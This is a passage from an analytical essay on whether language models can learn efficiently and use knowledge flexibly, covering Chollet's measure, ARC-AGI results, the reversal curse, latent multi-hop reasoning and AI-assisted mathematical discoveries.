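As a hypothetical example, two learners reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 200 of those bits and takes in 600 bits' worth of experience, and after practice it still has 400 bits of the solution to work out. Leaving out skill, which is equal, its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. The second starts with 700 bits built in by its developer and needs only 300 bits of experience, and after practice it has 100 bits left to work out. Its ratio is 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.1. Both would score the same on an exam, but the measure rates the first learner five times as intelligent.

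Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to building tests and says other definitions may also be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

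The measure also fits awkwardly with the first premise. The physics experts in the sorting experiments handled unfamiliar problems well largely because they had extensive, well-organised knowledge. Chollet's formula puts relevant knowledge in the denominator, so if a novice solved the same problem after the same practice, it would rate the novice as more intelligent than the expert. People can both use expert knowledge flexibly and learn efficiently, and critics say models lack both abilities, but evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

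### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to control for prior knowledge and experience. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, which infants seem to be born with or acquire very early. It includes small numbers, elementary geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits how much experience the test-taker can draw on.

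Each example in the first two versions of ARC-AGI is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after a rule is applied. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds to solve one from the second. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through small programs. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

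The foundation suspects that some of this progress comes from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The test then contains new puzzles of a familiar kind. As evidence, the foundation cites a transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC.

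The third version, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid, has a handful of possible actions, and must experiment to find out what they do and what counts as winning. Later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

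Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098, when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. When OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, the score rose to 99.9% and the cost fell to $18,817. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

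With the fuller memory and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won, and it acknowledges that this did not happen. People are still much cheaper. The cheaper of Astra's two runs cost roughly $340 per game across 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

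In these results, the "human-level" baseline for each level of a game is the median among the people who finished that level. The foundation kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it solved it completely. The ordinary person therefore scores well below 100%.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot learn anything new after training. Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement took less than six months. Developers may have trained on similar games, although the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Several models that do well on the older puzzles still fail on the new games. Inkling 2 Small, for instance, scores 81.7% on the second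 version of the test and 2.6% on the third. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite goal.

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% with the same weights, which shows how much depends on memory. Much of its apparent inability to work out the games came from losing what it had already worked out. OpenAI had found something similar with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two settings raised that model's score from an official 7.8% to 38.3%.

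### How much practice people and machines need

A child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 55 million by the age of ten. Leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is about 15 trillion words, some 270,000 times what the child hears. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and reason much better.

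Similarly, a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, or under 3,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's safety analysis of its robotaxis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which is more than 90,000 times as many.

Neither ratio compares equal skills. The language model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which is beyond a ten-year-old. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and the cars covered most of the miles counted in the ratio after they could already drive. The learner driver has also spent sixteen years watching objects move. Correcting for these differences shrinks the gap, but removing a factor of 90,000 would take a great many such corrections.

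A common objection is that evolution gave people a head start by shaping the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Chollet replies in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that evolution passes on very little information. Inherited knowledge is limited to what affects survival and stays true for a very long time, and people share most of it with other primates. Evolution therefore cannot have prepared people for recent inventions such as roundabouts. The size of the genome supports Chollet's claim, since it holds about six billion bits, whereas 500 billion weights at 16 bits each hold eight trillion.

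Evolution could, however, have supplied a very good way of learning. Chollet accepts this, and he counts inherited learning strategies as part of intelligence, not as prior knowledge to correct for. So the objection explains why people learn quickly without showing that models do. But it suggests that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning might produce a fast learner, as evolution did, even if the process is slow and wasteful. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are the best evidence so far that this can work. Its training used an enormous amount of data, but the trained model needed less experience of each game than people did.

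A developer has to train a model only once and can then copy the weights as often as it likes, so inefficient training is not always a serious defect. It becomes one where the data do not exist, as with a rare disease, a new branch of science or the habits of a particular client.

### Four demands on a learning method

Each standard asks something different of a learning method.

| Demand | Paid work (OpenAI) | Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Efficient learning (Chollet) |
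|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from little data | For rare or new work | In some reasoning tests | Central |
| Retention | For jobs that build up over weeks | A tenth of the score | Left out of the formula |
| Transfer | As far as workplaces differ | Through unfamiliar questions | Central |
| Learning without a ready-made reward | Where nobody can check results automatically | Hardly at all | In ARC-AGI-3, which hides the goal |

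Chollet's formula leaves out retention because, for simplicity, it has the learner start each task afresh, so an excellent learner that forgot everything after each task could still get a top score. Human-level AI in the sense used here has to meet all four demands, because people meet all four when they learn a job. A new accountant learns a client's peculiarities from a few meetings, remembers them next year, recognises the same trick in another client's books, and often has nobody to tell her whether a judgement was right.

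The last demand is hard for present training methods to meet. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows the field well and its answers can be checked exactly. Its games don't state a goal, but they still signal when the player has won. Many jobs give no such signal, or give it only years later.

Critics are most likely to set the bar too high on transfer, since a method that transferred as badly as people usually do would still be human-level. The same paper states that human reasoning, unlike that of models, is not bound by knowledge of a domain. The experiments with the fortress story suggest otherwise, because most people who had read the story did not apply it to the radiation problem until someone gave them a hint.

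### Whether a system could learn everything in advance

Someone who rejects the second premise can argue that a system needs to learn on the job only if its developers left something out of its training. People have to keep learning after school because one life is too short to practise everything, but a laboratory can train a model on every occupation at once. *ARC-AGI-3* partly supports this argument, because it accepts that dense enough coverage of a field can remove the need to adapt.

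In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a human-like learner would train on software in advance, since people don't rehearse every program they might one day need. He argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves. Models do differ from people in this way, but the preparation could still succeed, and for widely used software it might well.

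Combinations are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 1,000 workplace programs and a typical job uses five of them. A developer could train a model on all 1,000, but there are about eight trillion possible sets of five. The model will meet sets it has never practised and will cope only if it can flexibly combine what it knows, so training on every program cannot replace that ability.

Some knowledge is also missing from any training set because it is private, like a company's unwritten rules, or doesn't exist yet, like next year's discoveries. Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model that knew only the physics available before general relativity could arrive at the theory. Developers can release updated models, and OpenAI released at least four between July and November 2026, but then the developers are doing much of the learning. They notice the gap, gather the data and build the practice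 tasks, much as Block's programmers did the thinking for his conversation machine.

The objection is strongest against OpenAI's standard. If most paid work is common and changes slowly, a well-prepared model that combines skills well could do it with frequent updates from its makers. The objection fails against any standard that includes learning itself. Even under such a standard, the second premise requires only that the system keep learning after its release, which need not involve changing its weights. A model that could read a company's documents, keep good notes and work out the rest from a few examples would meet this requirement.

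## Tests that separate recall from flexible use in language models

The third premise is that current methods do not teach models to use knowledge flexibly. Researchers test for this ability by keeping a piece of knowledge fixed and changing what the model has to do with it.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the answer is 100. The method is the one children learn at school, except that carrying starts at nine. Seven plus two is nine, written as 10 in base 9, so you write 0 and carry 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is also nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. The same sum converted to base 10 is 25 + 56 = 81.

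Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. These are its percentages of correct answers:

| Base | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
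| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, though 9 and 11 are closest to 10. This is probably because programmers use bases 8 and 16 and write about them. If GPT-4 had learned addition only as a general method, the base should have made little difference.

The researchers changed ten other tasks in similar ways. In one, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, where guessing would get 50%, even though it could correctly identify the pieces' new positions. In another, they described a programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted a program's output 74% of the time in Python and 25% in the altered language.

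The model still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that did better on the familiar version of a task usually did better on the altered version too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that a model can do some of each.

An experiment on multiplication resembles the earlier comparison between knowing a times table and knowing the method. Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on most multiplication problems of up to four digits by two, holding back a fifth for testing. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that the model was nearly perfect on the problems it had trained on but did poorly on the others. In related tests, models sometimes reached the right product through wrong intermediate steps.

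### Whether the altered tasks are fair

People also slow down and make mistakes when a familiar rule changes. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse against the clock but expect them to succeed if they have time to think, which they did not test. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested it with puzzles about sequences of letters. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl becomes ijkm. If b and u swap places in the alphabet, so that b follows t, then qrst becomes qrsb. People stayed accurate when the alphabet changed, while every GPT model in the study got worse, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*.

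Some of the tests may also measure how well a model handles unfamiliar notation. Base 11 needs a letter as an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the next number in each base, and it was right 90% of the time in base 9. Unfamiliar notation therefore explains some of the errors, but not a fall in accuracy from 100% to 23%.

The prompt made a much bigger difference. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. They cannot have taught it addition from nothing, so it must already have had most of what it needed. The examples worked much like the hint in the fortress experiments. A failure that disappears with a better prompt still counts against flexible use, since an expert would not need the prompt. But it is a less serious defect than lacking the ability.

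GPT-4 is now an old model. The models that work out the unstated rules of ARC-AGI-3's games have to handle tasks far less familiar than arithmetic in a different base. The altered-rule results are still good evidence of how a model can come to depend on common conditions, but not of what models can do in late 2026.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but language models often cannot make this reversal. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named and measured this failure by training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", but gave the right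 description only 0.1% of the time when asked questions like "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" When the training facts put the name first, the model answered none of the reversed questions correctly and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that had also seen other facts in both orders.

A likely cause is how training adjusts the weights. When the network learns to predict B after A, it changes what it stores about A. That step doesn't reward it for also changing what it stores about B, even though the link will be useful later.

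The researchers found a similar pattern in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

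*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that swapping A and B isn't always valid.

In that 2026 paper, a reversal counts as fair only when the original fact supports the reversed one. For instance, "Tom is an actor" does not imply that any given actor is Tom. This objection doesn't affect the experiment with invented facts, because each description was meant to fit only one person.

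People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which backward recall fails completely. They also found that a model easily reverses a fact when it is in the context window. The failure occurs with facts the model stored in its weights during training.

More text alone doesn't remove the problem, since most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got much better results by training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success from adding a special kind of example to the training data. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*,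 instead used a different model design that learns to predict internal representations.

A fix may still fall short of what people do. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that let a model use text on both sides of a gap. These methods helped only when training explicitly made the model predict the item it would later have to produce. Even then, the researchers found little sign that the model stored one fact it could read in either direction. Their measurements suggested two separate entries, which would mean the model had memorised the fact once for each direction.

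### Facts that a model has stored but cannot use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested reversal alongside three other tasks in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*. They trained models on synthetic data, then asked them to recall a person's attribute, classify it (for example, as an even or odd number), compare two people's attributes, and name the person who has a given attribute (reversal). The models were excellent at recall, but they struggled with even the simplest classifications and comparisons unless they wrote out the relevant facts first, both in training and when answering. They scored near zero on reversal, whatever the prompt. GPT-4 showed the same weaknesses.

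A model may even fail at the first task if it has met each fact in only one form. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023) describes models that memorise facts but cannot produce them in answer to a question, a problem remedied by restating the facts in varied ways during pretraining. The failure may occur because a model can predict the next word of a fixed passage from the words just before it, without linking the fact to the name of the person it describes. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only dependable clue.

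Developers now apply this remedy on a large scale. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia training corpus in which language models rewrote much of the text. In Nvidia's comparisons, models trained on it averaged 3 and 7 points higher across ten benchmarks than models trained on the same amount of text from two other corpora. Nemotron-CC is also better filtered, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

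These results support a modest version of the third premise. Pretraining on a single statement of a fact can leave that knowledge inert in Whitehead's sense. Training on more varied text can fix this, and doing so only extends current methods. But models still learn less efficiently than people, since a person who hears once that a colleague was born in May can usually also say that she was born before June.

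### Concepts that a model can define but not apply

Those experiments deal with particular facts, but *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested general concepts. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a verse that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that the verse did not rhyme. The researchers call this combination *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin's fake villages.

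"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed on 40% of requests to produce an example under given constraints and on 40% of requests to edit one. Their failure rate for recognising examples was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so they got a little over a quarter of those yes-or-no answers wrong.

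Mancoridis and colleagues base their argument on the claim that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few, predictable ways. In their view, a person who can define a haiku can almost certainly recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same exams don't show what they understand. This is a good reason to distrust models' exam scores, but the researchers underestimate how often people, like Ryle's bad chess player, can recite every maxim without being able to apply them. They support their claim with examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Comparing the models with students who had just learned the definitions would give stronger evidence.

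A second test asked each model to produce an example or non-example of a concept, and later to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, did so about 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at applying concepts correctly.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a related gap in newer models, which were better at judging whether an answer is acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points worse at listing than at judging on one set of problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 8 points worse. With reasoning on, the gaps shrank to about 1 point and 3.5 points. Without reasoning, both models also had a large gap on code.

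### Combining two facts without writing anything down

A model that knows Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon should be able to say which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. If it has to answer immediately, it must find his age at death and use it to look up the element within a single pass through the network. Researchers call this *latent two-hop reasoning*, and it is harder than the earlier example of Dallas and the capital of Texas might suggest.

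Part of the difficulty is that a token passes through the layers once, in order. If the model finds "86" halfway through, only the remaining layers can use it to look up radon. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models found the linking item but their later layers often failed to use it. Once a model writes "86", the number becomes part of the input, and the second lookup can start from the first layer.

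A tester also has to rule out shortcuts. A model might correctly name the country that hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born only because her name often appears near "United States". Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) instead trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes combined an invented fact with one they already knew.

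Performance on well-known facts has improved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote new questions like the one about Tesla and allowed no written reasoning:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-fact questions. Gemini's scores are somewhat less certain, because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning and had to suppress it indirectly. Having the models process the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering raised Gemini's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%. Those numbers contain no information about the question, so they must help by letting the network do more computation before it answers.

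The same post reports results that settle a January 2023 forecast by Leo Gao, who predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly all 128 times. On a harder question that added the step of naming the element with a given atomic number, Opus 4.5 was wrong every time, while Gemini was right 80% of the time.

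Smaller models still fail at very simple versions of these tests. Allen-Zhu gave models of up to eight billion weights three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had them complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when unrelated text surrounded the statements. These were base models, tested before any reinforcement learning. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining so that models learn to reason while they are learning facts.

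Zhang and Chen (2026) give critics a stronger argument in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, because their experiment suggests that the training signal itself is the problem. They built a network that passes its text through the same layers twice and feeds the linking item into the second pass as if it were a new word. When they trained it to predict only the answers, two of its three variants combined facts almost perfectly, including facts whose linking item had never appeared in a two-fact example. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy at combining facts rose and then declined, although it could still recall both facts. The data were synthetic, and Gemini's results show that ordinary training does not rule out the skill at a larger scale, but the skill may require far more training than it should.

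### What written reasoning and reinforcement learning changed

Most of these failures shrink when a model can write before it answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made models much more likely to write at length first. This understandably helps with problems that take several steps, but, more surprisingly, it also helps models recall single facts that require no steps.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but cannot recall directly. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, but only a small share of those they had not stored. Between 10% and 20% of all the facts tested were accessible only through thinking. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, so it narrows the reversal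 gap without changing how the facts are stored. The model could do this by listing famous actors and checking each one's mother, which turns a backward question into several forward ones.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons for the improvement. Extra tokens give the network more computation whatever their content, as with the counting in Greenblatt's experiment. Writing down related facts also makes the right one easier to retrieve, although writing down a false fact makes a false answer more likely.

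Reasoning models do not automatically retrieve their stored knowledge well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a simple cue to think improved one model's recall by about one point on two sets of factual questions. Reinforcement learning on such questions enabled models to recall more of what they had stored. Training can thus partly replace the kind of hint used in the earlier experiments on transfer.

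A human-level standard cannot reasonably forbid a model from writing its way to an answer. Critics may object, correctly, that such a model does not have the knowledge readily available, but human experts also use paper, and the physics students who sorted problems best took longer than the beginners did. The weakness matters more when nothing prompts the model to look for the relevant knowledge. In the fraud program example, a model can reason well about base rates once it has thought of them, but reasoning at length about the wording of the dismissal letters would not help.

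The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that models trained with current methods cannot use knowledge flexibly at all. The evidence supports the weaker claim that models use facts stored in their weights less flexibly than facts in their context, and that closing this gap takes varied training text, extra computation or both.

### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

Karpathy has suggested that language models memorise so many facts that it gets in the way of their reasoning. He thinks researchers should look for a "cognitive core", a model that keeps the methods of thinking, drops most of the facts and looks up what it needs.

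Some of the evidence fits this. In a test of logic by Wu and colleagues, models were more often right when the premises were true in the real world, although that doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows. Larger models also tend to stick to a memorised answer when a document contradicts it. Facts in the context window are easier for models to use than facts in the weights. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-fact and three-fact question correctly, though the tables reduced the task mostly to matching entries.

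None of this shows that removing facts would improve a model's reasoning. Models probably have enough space for both. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024) estimates that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, so a model with seven billion weights could hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, and leading models are far larger. Developers also haven't stripped knowledge from the models that combine facts best. A direct test would be to train two models on the same reasoning material, train only one of them on a large store of facts as well, and compare them on problems that supply every fact needed.

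Even if the leaner model won that comparison, without much stored knowledge it might fail to search for what it needs. To look something up, one has to suspect that it exists and is relevant. The physics experts recognised conservation of energy in problems that never mentioned it because they already knew a great deal of physics.

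## Solving open problems and inventing new concepts

In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had made no discoveries. A model's training text covers far more diseases and drugs than any doctor has read about. Patel thought that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice connections nobody had made, such as a drug for one illness that should also relieve another. The lack of such discoveries looked like strong evidence for the third premise, because the models had the knowledge but seemed unable to do anything new with it.

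In October 2025 it was still reasonable to ask whether language models could solve open problems. That month an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, replied that the model had only found solutions in published papers. Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and Bloom was an author of the companion paper.

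The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in early October 2026. The manuscripts include a computer-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. This success rate is not low for problems that specialists had failed to solve.

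Models can therefore make discoveries, at least in mathematics. How much this counts against the third premise depends on what the models contributed and how they found it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a panel has *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a given position. For example, a rule might require that switch 1 is on, switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying them all means checking up to 2ⁿ settings. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some fixed *c* above zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time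 Refutation*.

Models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm even counts the settings that obey every rule. Leaving aside smaller factors, its running time is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is.

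Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the method that takes up most of OpenAI's paper and gives a slightly weaker bound. Counting is easy when the switches divide into groups and no rule involves more than one group, because one can count the good settings for each group and multiply the counts. Hard puzzles don't divide like this, so the algorithm adds an adjustable quantity T that changes which switches a rule involves.

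Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules, but the rules share switch 2, so the puzzle does not split into independent parts. They then replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. The scores of all the settings now add up to 5 − 2T. When T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3 and the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three valid settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so moving back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the total to 5, the count for the original puzzle. In larger puzzles the line becomes a more complicated curve, and the hard part is finding enough values of T at which the puzzle nearly splits.

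Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. That is about as much text as a hundred novels, which is a lot of work by human standards but far too little for a blind search through possible proofs to succeed.

Many of the ideas were already in the literature. Dias and Lima trace counting using polynomial identities back to Leslie Valiant's work in the 1970s. The step that reduces a puzzle to ones with few rules per switch is an established technique called sparsification, and Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works. But nobody had combined such ideas in a way that contradicted the hypothesis. This is close to what Patel had asked for, a discovery made by connecting things that people already knew.

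The algorithm has no practical use, though that doesn't make the idea any less original. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. Szeider (2026) finds in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

### The invariant subspace problem

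A linear operator is a rule that turns each vector into another while preserving addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator maps at least one line into itself. In a space with infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no such line. For example, the *shift* moves every entry in an endless list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It maps no line into itself, but it maps the set of lists that begin with zero into itself.

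The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. A Hilbert space is a vector space with well-behaved lengths and angles, and "bounded" means that the operator stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample that one of its Claude models had found, an operator built from small shifting blocks. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long.

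Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples to the invariant subspace problem decades earlier in certain Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. A model that confused these with Hilbert spaces might have presented an old result as a new one, as happened with the Erdős problems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ruled this out by tracing every definition in the formal statement, and the proof passed three independent checkers. For Hilbert spaces, the literature if anything pointed toward a positive answer, which Enflo himself had argued for in a 2023 posting.

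### The Navier–Stokes equations and a dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. The work began on 1 September with a model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that it took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years.

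The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes where the method came from. He says OpenAI took up the approach he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using on related problems after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The Next Web notes that OpenAI first described its result to journalists without publishing the proof, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted machine-checkable preprints. OpenAI has since released a formal proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof of blow-up with no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI, according to a post by the mathematician Terence Tao.

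The dispute affects what we can conclude about models from the result, as well as who deserves credit. Even a rumour that a certain approach works would help a solver know where to look, much as the hint helped people who had read the fortress story. On either account, OpenAI's agents carried out an extremely difficult proof, but if Buckmaster is right, they did not choose the approach unaided. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is therefore better evidence of originality, because Anthropic reports that no human contributed to the core algorithm.

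### Whether the models only search harder

One might object that these systems succeed by trying enormous numbers of ideas, most of them bad. There is some truth in this. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again. It spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, and came back with a new lower bound rather than a proof of the hypothesis, Anthropic reports. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. (A proof of the hypothesis itself, made with AI, followed in November 2026.)

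A model that tries hundreds of ideas has to use what it knows at each step to propose something plausible, see why it fails and decide what to try next. This is very different from trying ideas at random. Human mathematicians also discard most of their ideas. Models may need more attempts, but that would again be a criticism of their efficiency, not evidence that they can only recite.

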